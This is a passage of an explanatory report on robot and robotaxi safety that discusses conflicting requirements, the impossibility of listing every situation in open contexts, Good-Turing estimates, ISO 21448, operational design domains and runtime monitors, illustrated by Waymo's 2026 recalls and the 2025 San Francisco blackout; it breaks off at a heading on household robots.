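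Within weeks, in late November 2026, Waymo issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its cars, because they could fail to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). As at school buses, the car obeys a signal to stop and then moves too early. However, news reports of the recall do not give a technical cause, so it is too early to attribute it to another conflict between requirements. Waymo's other recalls of 2026, over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, mainly concern where its cars should operate, which a later section covers.

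### Priority orders, exceptions and weights

Engineers commonly settle a conflict between requirements by ranking them, writing an exception into one, or giving each a numerical weight. Any of these methods would have kept Waymo's cars behind the stop arm in the ordinary case, but each can fail in others.

Under a **fixed priority order**, the robot considers a lower requirement only when choosing among actions that satisfy the higher ones. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are a fictional example. For the school bus, the order puts rule 1 above rule 2, which is how Waymo described its fix. Engineers can explain such an order to a regulator in a sentence, and the robot follows it whatever it predicts the bus will do.

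But the higher rule protects the children only when the software determines that it applies. On 12 January, the agent answered "No", which removed rule 1 from consideration, so its rank made no difference.

An order can also be too rigid. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a Waymo car that has stopped 30 metres short of a school bus. The car could pull forward a few metres and to the side without passing the bus or going near a child. A strict reading of "stay stopped" forbids this, however urgent the ambulance's call and however small the movement. If the bus had broken down with its stop arm stuck out, the car would wait until somebody intervened.

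A long list of requirements is also hard to rank. Twenty requirements form 190 pairs, and engineers would have to check, for each pair, whether the ranking gives the right result in every situation where the two could conflict.

**Explicit exceptions.** Engineers can instead rewrite rule 2 as "if the car is holding up a priority vehicle, move out of its way, unless a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out." This settles that one conflict and leaves every other pair of requirements as it was. They can also handle the stranded bus by adding "unless a police officer directs the car past" to rule 1.

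Exceptions are another list of situations, and the people who write them can leave some out. Suppose the bus driver folds in the stop arm a moment too early, while a child is still crossing. The exception to rule 2 ends when the signals stop. The bus is now ready to leave, so rule 2 requires the car to move when it should wait. Only the separate requirement not to hit people still keeps the car from moving.

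Each exception also requires the software to recognise something new. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through is not actually a police officer. Hogan is discussing hand signals in general, but the exception for police officers raises the same question. At a school bus, the person waving might be a parent in a hurry. Once there are many exceptions, two of them can also conflict.

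**Weighted penalties.** The software assigns each violation a penalty, multiplies it by the violation's probability, and chooses the action with the lowest total. Unlike a fixed order of priority, this method accounts for how serious each violation would be. It could let the car make room for the ambulance, because the penalty for moving a few metres would be much smaller than the penalty for a long delay.

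An invented calculation shows the weakness. Let passing a bus with active signals cost 100 points, and holding up a priority vehicle 1 point per second. The bus will need another 120 seconds to load. If *p* is the probability that this is a school bus with active signals, and *q* the probability that the car is holding up a priority vehicle, then

cost of driving on = 100 × *p*

cost of staying = 120 × *q*

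| Situation | *p* | *q* | Driving on | Staying | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | 0.99 | 0.1 | 99 | 12 | Stays |
| New prediction method | 0.99 | 0.9 | 99 | 108 | Drives on |
| Old method, but the remote agent answers "No" | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 12 | Drives on |

In the second row, the software still assigns a probability close to 1 to the bus having its signals on, and the weights are unchanged. The new predictions alone raise *q* and reverse the decision. Waymo has not published whether its software uses weights in this way, but it reported the same effect. In the third row, one wrong answer from a person is enough to reverse the decision.

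Raising the penalty for passing a bus to, say, 10,000 points would make the car stay every time, even after the agent's mistake, because driving on would then carry a penalty of 9,900 points in the first two rows and 500 in the third. But the car would also wait for an ordinary parked bus whenever the software estimated a 5 per cent chance that the signals were on. It would wait there for two minutes even if it were certainly holding up an ambulance, because the penalty for that delay is only 120 points. With a penalty this large for passing a bus, the car behaves almost as it would under a fixed priority order, and has the same problem with the ambulance.

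A fixed order of requirements is probably the best starting point for the school bus, because the law already sets which one comes first. It would still need a few exceptions, such as one for a police officer's directions, and a strict check that the signals are off before the car moves. Many other conflicts have no legal answer. For example, the hospital robot may meet a slow-moving patient in a narrow corridor while carrying an urgent blood sample, and its makers must decide how long it should wait before asking the patient to let it pass.

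## Why the list of situations cannot be completed

Uber, Cruise and Waymo each changed their rules after an incident exposed what was missing or wrong. Many safety researchers hold that nobody can list every situation a robot can meet in an *open context*, meaning surroundings that nobody can fully describe while designing the system. Streets, homes and hospital corridors are open contexts, while a fenced-off factory cell where one robot arm welds one type of part is close to a closed one. A complete list would be better than correcting rules after incidents, because developers could decide in advance what the robot should do in each situation and test it against the list.

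### The open-context argument

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, give the fullest version of the argument. With some additions from other authors, it has four premises:

- A situation is a combination of many factors.
- Many harmful combinations are individually rare.
- The world changes, partly in response to the robot.
- People cannot state in advance everything they expect of the robot.

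The situations the hospital robot can face depend on factors such as people's postures, the state of the floor, the lighting and what is standing in the corridor. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) calculate the number of possible situations by multiplying together the number of values each factor can take. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million combinations. An engineer who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than 18 years. An eleventh factor with five values would increase that to more than 90 years.

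A computer can work through a list of that length. The harder problem is the factors that nobody has put on the list. Poddey and colleagues argue that an open context has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, and that the relevant ones also depend on the robot. Metal structures matter to a robot with radar, for example, while heat may matter only to one with a thermal sensor. Most differences do not change what the robot should do. The colour of a nurse's shoes does not, although it might affect what the detector reports. The argument requires only that engineers cannot tell beforehand which differences matter, not that there are infinitely many.

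*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects incidents so rare that few people would have listed them. One robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes driving conditions as long-tailed and possibly heavy-tailed, which means that very rare cases can together make up a substantial share of the total.

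A hypothetical example shows why the tail of rare situations matters. Suppose two fleets each have one harmful incident per million miles. After 100 million miles, which Waymo's cars had passed by July 2025 according to NHTSA, the engineers permanently fix every kind of harmful situation the fleets have met.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harmful situation | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
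| Incidents in 100 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds met by then | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Rate of incidents after the fixes | Close to zero | 99% of the old rate |

The two fleets are equally dangerous at first, and their engineers investigate about the same number of incidents. But by the end, one team has almost solved its problem while the other has made very little progress.

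*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) distinguishes complex surroundings from open ones. City traffic is complex because it contains a vast number of types of things, each with many properties. It is also open because new types, properties and behaviours can appear quickly and without notice, as electric scooters did. With enough effort, engineers might finish a list of situations for surroundings that were only complex, but a list for open surroundings would go out of date.

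Some of the change is a response to the robots. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) expect people in cities to adapt their behaviour to automated vehicles. In the hospital, nurses who learn that the robot always stops might start stepping out in front of it. However long the makers had filmed the corridors before the robot arrived, they could not have recorded this habit.

**Unstated expectations.** Poddey and colleagues distinguish what people said they wanted from what they meant. Developers, customers and the public can often say what a system should do in a particular setting once someone describes it. They cannot consider every setting beforehand, so they state their expectations in general terms that leave room for interpretation. Cruise's missing check for a person under the car is an example, because the need for it was obvious once someone raised the question.

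Engineers cannot complete the list by observing the world for any practical length of time, because there are too many combinations of circumstances and many of them are rare. The world also changes, so a complete list would become incomplete. Because people leave some expectations unstated, even a complete list of situations would lack some of the right responses. Nobody could therefore show that a list has no dangerous gaps, although this does not prove that any particular list has one. The argument does not depend on machine learning, since a robot with only hand-written rules would encounter the same situations.

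### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues, who come from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. They trace the gap to three sources:

- the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings
- the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself
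- the transfer of decisions from people to the system

The surroundings are the open context already discussed. The transfer of decisions from people to machines explains why incomplete specifications caused less trouble when a person was in charge. For a car with a driver, engineers can write "return control to the driver" for every situation they have not dealt with. Burton and colleagues point out that without a driver, the specification has to cover what the car does in all situations, including those where it cannot reach a completely safe state. In the hospital, a porter with a trolley decides without instructions whether to squeeze past a family standing around a bed. When a robot takes over the trolley, its makers have to decide this for it, even though the corridor is the same.

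The system's own complexity matters most for learned components. Training on examples spares developers from writing the specification, but Burton and colleagues argue that developers must then show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. That is difficult when a model's answers are unstable. In their example, a model assigns a probability of 83 per cent to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it assigns 26 per cent to a human and 67 per cent to a road sign.

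The gap also appears in medicine. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, an advisory program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Because the program uses only the patient's electronic record, it may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient has had too much. Doctors intend the treatment to suit the patient, but some of what they use to judge this is not in the record.

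### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for dangers of this kind, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448. It covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, because either the specification is insufficient or the technology does not perform well enough. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification.

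Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. This gives four areas, here with examples from the hospital:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a nurse walks past on a dry floor | Area 2: the floor is wet, and the makers have realised that the robot brakes too late on it |
| Unknown | Area 4: a clown visits the children's ward, and the detector reports the clown correctly | Area 3: a patient is lying on the floor, and nobody has thought of this |

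According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, engineers evaluate the risk of the known hazardous scenarios in area 2 and change the design until that risk is acceptable. For area 3, they search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by varying conditions systematically or at random, and use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. A scenario they discover this way moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful redesign can move it to area 1.

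Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team can halve the number of scenarios in area 3 and hardly reduce the danger if the frequent or deadly ones remain.

The standard therefore does not demand a complete list. Koopman and Widen object that it still assumes developers can make the specification complete enough before releasing the car. That is fair, but the standard also requires a plan for monitoring cars in use, and engineers may have to reconsider the risk when they discover a new hazard or traffic rules change. The statistical demand is harder to meet, because showing that area 3 is safe enough requires some estimate of how often the robot will meet things engineers have never seen.

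### Estimating the unseen

Such an estimate exists, and it is surprisingly simple. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Suppose that the hospital robot has had N encounters and that its makers have sorted them into kinds, such as "nurse walking" or "bed coming the other way". Let n₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then

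probability that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

With N = 10,000 and n₁ = 40, this is 0.4 per cent, or one encounter in 250. A robot with 250 encounters a day would meet something new about once a day.

If we pick one of the 10,000 encounters at random, its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if it occurred exactly once. This is true of 40 encounters, so the chance of picking one that is new compared with the rest is 40 in 10,000. The next encounter has about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same corridors in the same way as the earlier ones. Strictly, the calculation applies to a record of 9,999 encounters, but the difference is negligible at this sample size.

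Engineers can also apply the estimate to harmful incidents alone, which gives very different results for the two fleets in the earlier table. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds of harmful situation, about 99 of the 100 incidents would be the only one of their kind, so about 99 per cent of future incidents would be of new kinds too. In the fleet with ten kinds, almost every kind would have occurred several times, and the estimate would be close to zero. A team that keeps finding a different cause behind each incident can therefore expect little improvement from the next fix.

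The estimate has three important limits.

The encounters have to be independent draws from the same surroundings. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis, one of which was attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network. If ten cars stop for the same reason on the same evening and an engineer counts ten encounters instead of one, this kind of encounter will seem common and be left out of n₁, making the estimate too low. Recordings can also come from the wrong time or place. A hospital that recorded its 10,000 encounters in summer has not sampled the winter, when there may be beds in the corridors. The estimate also doesn't cover encounters that arise because people have changed their habits since the recording.

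Someone has to decide what counts as a kind of encounter, and the estimate depends heavily on that decision. If every encounter is its own kind, n₁ equals N and the estimate is 100 per cent. If "encounter" is the only kind, the estimate is zero. Pal and colleagues show the effect with 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings belonged to kinds with too few examples. Sorting can also hide a new situation. If the makers file the fainted patient under "obstacle on the floor", together with dropped towels, the estimate will not count the patient as new.

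The situations in the 0.4 per cent differ in severity, from a new model of tea trolley to a patient on the floor. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that not every rare case is difficult, even if the developers never saw it. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying the probability of each thinly covered kind of situation by a weight for the harm it could do. This works for new combinations of known factors, since engineers can judge how bad "patient lying down, wet floor, dim light" would be without having met it, but they cannot weight a factor they have not thought of.

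### Rare events in large fleets

How soon a fleet encounters a rare event depends on how far it drives. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to cover ten million miles. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in October 2025, so they would encounter a once-in-ten-million-mile event about every five weeks. A year later the company was driving 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, the interval shortens to about 18 days.

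Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a Semafor report that the company plans to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by that date. If each car drives as much as now, the same event would happen about every four days. Cruise estimated that its own fault would occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's mileage of autumn 2026, a fault that rare would occur between two and twenty times a year.

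A company therefore cannot dismiss a situation as too rare to matter just because none of its engineers has seen it, even though no individual mile has become more dangerous. Testing also helps less than one might hope. After ten million miles of test driving, there is still a 37 per cent chance that an event that occurs on average once every ten million miles has not happened.

### Objections to the argument

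**A robot does not need a list of every situation to respond correctly.** People brake for a fallen tree without first looking up "fallen tree" in their memory. Engineers can likewise write a rule that applies to situations they never thought of. The University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), a blog post by the safety engineer Simon Burton, describes one such set of rules, Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These rules set general mathematical limits on the paths a car may take. In the hospital, the rule "drive only onto floor that the sensors show to be free, and only as fast as the robot can stop" would protect the fainted patient even though it does not mention fainting.

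This is a strong reply to the premises about combinations and rarity, because one rule can cover millions of combinations. It is a weaker reply to the other two. The rule still assumes that the floor has enough grip and that the sensors can recognise free floor, and a change in the surroundings can make such assumptions false. General responses can also be wrong, even stopping when in doubt. A car that stops in front of a fire engine is following a cautious rule where people expect it to do something else. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a number that later rose to 74, though Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed harm to a person in these cases.

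Engineers can make a robot's response depend more on the situation, but they then need to know more about the situations it will meet. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares a mobile robot that only makes emergency stops with one that steers around people and objects. The second robot has to predict their speed and direction. In an open work yard with cyclists and many other moving objects, its manoeuvre may be wrong for a type of object that the engineers did not know about. A good general rule therefore replaces most of the list of situations but leaves a shorter list of exceptions, which is also hard to complete.

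**Broad classes can cover unlisted cases.** Westhofen and colleagues want engineers to build a finite catalogue of abstract scenarios, organised around factors associated with danger. One example is a kindergarten near the road at pick-up time. Children are likely to be nearby and may behave unpredictably, and a car can prepare for this without a separate entry for each thing a child might do. The entry "after a collision, a person is under the car" would have let Cruise prepare in the same way.

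This objection is also directed at combinations and rarity, and a list of broad classes can indeed be far shorter than a list of situations. But a class helps only if the same response suits everything in it. Uber's class "other" covered every unlisted object in a sense, but its prediction, "standing still", was wrong for the woman in Tempe. Classes can also be too broad to be useful. *When and How Severely (2026)*, a test of driving models under sensor noise, found that a single limit on tolerable noise was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. A company using that limit would rule out conditions in which its cars could drive.

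The University of York post describes the difficulty as finding the right level of abstraction. A list with too much detail would be endless, but one with too little leaves out properties that matter for safety. Engineers often learn which properties those are from an accident. Because the environment is open, the robot may also encounter something that fits none of the listed classes.

**Models trained on the internet bring common sense.** Online text and images include many descriptions of people fainting and of how others should respond. A robot with a model trained on this material may respond sensibly to a patient on the floor even if its makers never mentioned one. The objection applies most directly to unstated expectations, because such data contains much of what people leave out of a specification. It also weakens the premise about rarity, because an event that happens once a decade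 in one hospital may appear thousands of times online.

A later section covers how well robots do in tests of common sense, but part of the argument holds even if they do well. The National Academies report explains that a network learns to represent only the features that help with its training task. If a new type of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may not recognize it as new. Developers counter this by making the training data as diverse as possible, but the data may still not vary in every way that will matter. Some expectations are also local. The hospital decides whether the robot should wait beside the patient, call a nurse or clear the corridor for the emergency team, and that decision is not on the internet.

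A robot's makers could largely make up for the lack of a guarantee by showing that it responds correctly to 999 out of 1,000 new situations, but to show this they would need a sample of situations that they did not think of themselves. Burton and colleagues described this problem, in which the difficulty moves from writing the specification to showing that the behaviour is right.

One objection is that human drivers have no complete specification either, since examiners license them after a test that covers only a few of the situations they will meet. The objection is compatible with all four premises. It succeeds against the inference some readers draw from them, that a robot with an incomplete specification is too dangerous to use, because a robot with an unfinished list can still be safer than a person. Poddey and colleagues themselves write that a complex system in an open context will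 never be free of all risk, and they make the absence of *unreasonable* risk the goal.

However, the comparison does not show that a robot is safe enough. A driving test can be short because the examiner relies on what the learner already understands about children, ice and impatient people. A robot's makers have to supply evidence that it has that understanding. Human drivers also make their mistakes separately, whereas a fleet shares its software and any fault in it, as happened with the school buses. But shared software can also be corrected quickly. Waymo could update some 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, which is faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 drivers.

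Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers also make every type of mistake found in the robotaxi incidents they collected, but they object to using "safer than a human driver" as the only criterion. A fair baseline is hard to find because robots and people drive on different roads and in different conditions. An average can also conceal who bears the risk. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. A fleet could have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and still delay ambulances more often for the people who live there.

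## Limiting where and when a robot operates

A robot's makers cannot list every situation it might encounter, but they can keep it out of many of them. If the hospital's delivery robot never drives onto a wet floor, nobody has to specify how it should brake there. Makers set such limits in the robot's operational design domain (ODD).

### What an ODD contains

California's regulations define an ODD as the specific domain in which an automated system's makers designed it to operate properly. They name geographic area, type of road, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and leave room for other constraints. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities commission, sets out the ODD that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for the company's cars in November 2025:

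- **Roads:** all types, including freeways, parking lots and driveways
- **Speeds:** all speed limits
- **Weather:** all rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road
- **Times:** day and night
- **Area:** two mapped regions, one in Northern and one in Southern California

Waymo writes the operational design domain (ODD) for its cars, and the DMV approves it and can restrict it later. Waymo decides each day how much of the ODD to use, and it can set tighter limits for some or all of its cars, for instance at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident, according to The Robot Report.

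In Zave and Jackson's scheme, an ODD turns some domain assumptions into limits on where the robot goes. Instead of assuming that every floor is dry, the makers of the hospital robot commit to using it only on dry floors, so that their safety argument applies wherever it drives. How well this works depends on how reliably they can keep the robot inside the ODD.

People easily confuse the ODD with three other sets of conditions:

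| Conditions | Who or what determines them | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD | The makers, sometimes with a regulator's approval | Ground-floor corridors with dry floors, day and night |
| The limits in force today | Whoever runs the robots | The same, without the corridor that builders are repainting |
| The conditions the robot meets | The surroundings | A floor that a cleaner has just mopped |
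| The conditions in the training data | Whoever recorded and selected the data | Ground-floor corridors on summer days |

The robot can still encounter the wet floor even though its operational design domain (ODD) excludes it. The ODD includes corridors at night, but the detector was never trained on one. An ODD describes the conditions in which a team intends the robot to operate, so the team can write "day and night" without a single recording made after dark. Likewise, including "all speed limits" in Waymo's ODD doesn't show that its cars drive well at each of them. Only testing can show that, and Waymo says it completes a thorough validation before it runs cars without drivers in a new area.

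### Checking the limits during operation

A *runtime monitor* checks during operation that the robot's inputs, outputs or surroundings are still within stated limits. It triggers a fallback if the robot is outside a limit or about to cross it. For example, the hospital robot's monitor might compare the robot's position with a map of permitted corridors ten times a second and stop the robot at the edge of the map.

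Position and time of day are easy to check. Heavy rain is fairly easy too, because it falls on the car itself, where a windscreen sensor can measure it. A weather service can confirm the reading. Rain also usually builds up over minutes, so a slightly late measurement does little harm.

A road flooded round the next bend is much harder to check, because no sensor on the car can see it. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared on the wet road, and its software takes half a second to react. It needs

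17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 49 metres

to stop. If the bend hides everything more than 30 metres ahead, the car will enter the water however good its detector is. It would have to approach the bend at about 30 mph to stop in time. Even in plain view, the surface of the water does not reveal its depth, which determines whether the car can get through.

Engineers can instead monitor something related that they can measure, such as recent rainfall combined with a map of low-lying roads. This substitute keeps cars off some roads that are wet but passable, and it misses a flood caused by a burst water main in dry weather.

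### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow down for such water without stopping.

The car detected the water but responded wrongly. Waymo's report does not explain why. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, so slowing down seems like a sensible compromise unless the water is deep.

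The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. This interim remedy covered all 3,791 recalled vehicles. The report mentions no change to what the cars did on reaching water, so a car that met a flood outside the excluded conditions would presumably still have slowed down and driven on.

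Limits were a good first response because Waymo could apply them within hours, while new driving software would have needed testing first. But Waymo added them only after a car had driven into the water. The operational design domain (ODD) approved in California, which did not apply in Texas, allows driving in all rain and doesn't mention what rain can do to a road. People write an ODD in advance, so it can omit things like any other specification.

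The new limits did not end the problem. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and, as SFist (2026) reported, because its cars were driving into flooded areas. TTNews quoted the company as working on "additional software safeguards". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report appears to be public as of early December 2026.

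### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks that spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

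Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

These faults cause a limit to fail in different ways. A car that does not recognise a construction zone cannot apply a rule against entering one. Recognising cones and signs requires learned components, and if the monitor relies on the same components as the driving software, one mistake can make both fail. A car that recognises the zone but gives priority to avoiding something else has a conflict between requirements, as with the school buses. Better recognition would not help, because the software weighs the closed lane against other considerations.

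Waymo's remedy addressed both. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one, which is a useful precaution because the car does not have to be certain. Waymo also improved its methods for identifying planned roadworks in advance, which gives the cars information that does not depend on their cameras. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

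The incursions returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the last three came after Waymo's 6 November software update, which was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with at least 13 cars in 38 days in the spring. Without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the rate fell. It is also unclear whether the causes were the same.

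A car can meet road closures that no schedule of roadworks would include. On 6 November, for example, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, calling the cars' freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It announced a recall of its whole fleet over the closed lanes while still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles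 and other hazards.

In both the spring and the autumn, the fallback replaced a limit the cars could not reliably recognise ("no closed lanes") with one they could check against a map ("no freeways"). The second limit is enforceable, but it also excludes every open freeway lane.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there. They were still inside their approved operational design domain (ODD), which covered the roads, the weather and the hour but set no condition about electricity or the mobile phone network.

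Waymo had also specified that its cars should treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance first. So many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The city's mayor said there had been word of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

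To see how quickly such a backlog can form, suppose there are 1,000 cars and ten remote agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together, the agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car needs help once every five hours, so the agents receive 200 requests an hour, a sixth of what they can handle.

Now the lights go out, and each moving car asks three times an hour. The cars would make 3,000 requests an hour if they all kept moving, so a queue grows. Cars in the queue make no new requests, and the queue stops growing when the cars still moving make exactly as many requests as the agents can answer:

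moving cars × 3 = 1,200, so 400 cars are moving and 600 are waiting

With 600 cars in the queue and agents answering 1,200 requests an hour, each car waits half an hour. Doubling the number of agents would leave 200 cars waiting five minutes each. If each car asked only once an hour, ten agents could keep up.

Waymo chose to reduce the need for confirmation requests. It wrote that it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but fewer of the cars' decisions will get a second opinion.

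The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Before Waymo published its account, experts quoted by Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. In the post *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a Stanford-affiliated legal scholar, suggested the same, but also that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account best fits the last possibility. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered could matter as much as their speed.

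Remote assistance had enough capacity for isolated difficulties. People who design such a fallback assume that cars will need it at different times, but in a blackout the whole fleet needs it at once. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman called it a preview of what would happen in an earthquake.

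### When stopping is unsafe

According to Waymo's ODD filing, a car that meets conditions outside its limits should reach a *minimal risk condition*. This is the industry's term for a stable state, usually parked or stopped, that a car enters when it should not continue its trip. Stopping is an attractive response to any gap in a specification because a stationary car cannot run into anyone.

Stopping is the wrong response when the danger comes from other traffic, from the place itself, or from what the car is blocking. A car that stops in a fast freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in rising water may strand its passengers. A car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. The hospital delivery robot may stop in front of doors that an emergency team is about to use. Moving can be just as harmful, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. The fallback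 therefore needs its own specification, with separate assumptions about the surroundings.

Smith has argued for four years that there should be a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, defines the term. At level 4 the car handles its own fallback, while at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. In Smith's view, a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote advice when a human driver would not. A minimum requirement would stop companies from counting every halt as a safe outcome, but it is hard to set because a car that breaks down sometimes has nowhere better to stop than a traffic lane.

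A robot also needs time to stop safely before conditions exceed its limits. A car on a long freeway bridge needs several minutes to reach an exit and park. If its monitor reacts only once the rain is too heavy to drive in, the car has to drive through that rain until it can park. The monitor must therefore act on a forecast, or at a lower rainfall than the car can handle, which makes the usable operational design domain (ODD) smaller than the range of conditions in which the car could drive.

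When California officials close an area as an emergency zone, no driverless car may enter it and any car already inside must leave. In a blackout like San Francisco's in December, cars waiting for a remote answer might be unable to leave. The same rules introduced standards for remote operations staff, according to Automotive Fleet. But staffing for an ordinary day would not have been enough during that blackout.

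### What a narrow ODD costs

Every limit on where and when a robot operates takes away some of its usefulness. Because of Waymo's restrictions in May, passengers could not take a freeway to San Francisco's airport on a holiday weekend, and four other cities had no service. In November, the company withdrew from freeways in all five metropolitan areas where it had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

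A limit can also keep the robot from working when people need it most. If cleaners mop the hospital's corridors from five to seven in the morning, and nurses send most blood samples to the laboratory during the same two hours, a robot restricted to dry floors is little help.

Narrowing an ODD may reduce safety, because people may still make the same trips in human-driven cars. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that held everywhere, each passenger who switched to a human-driven car would face a higher risk of a serious crash. However, in January 2026 Waymo described its comparison as one for surface streets, so it is weak evidence for continuing to run the cars on freeways. It is better evidence against suspending a whole city's service for longer than the weather requires.

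A company can reduce these drawbacks by making its limits more precise, but precise limits need better monitors. A car can follow the rule "no freeways" with only a map, but to follow "no freeways with a lane closed in the next mile" it must also recognise cones and have current information from the road authority. Excluding all freeways is justified for now, since Waymo changed its cars' software or operations three times in 2026 to deal with closures, and more incursions followed each time.

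### Household robots

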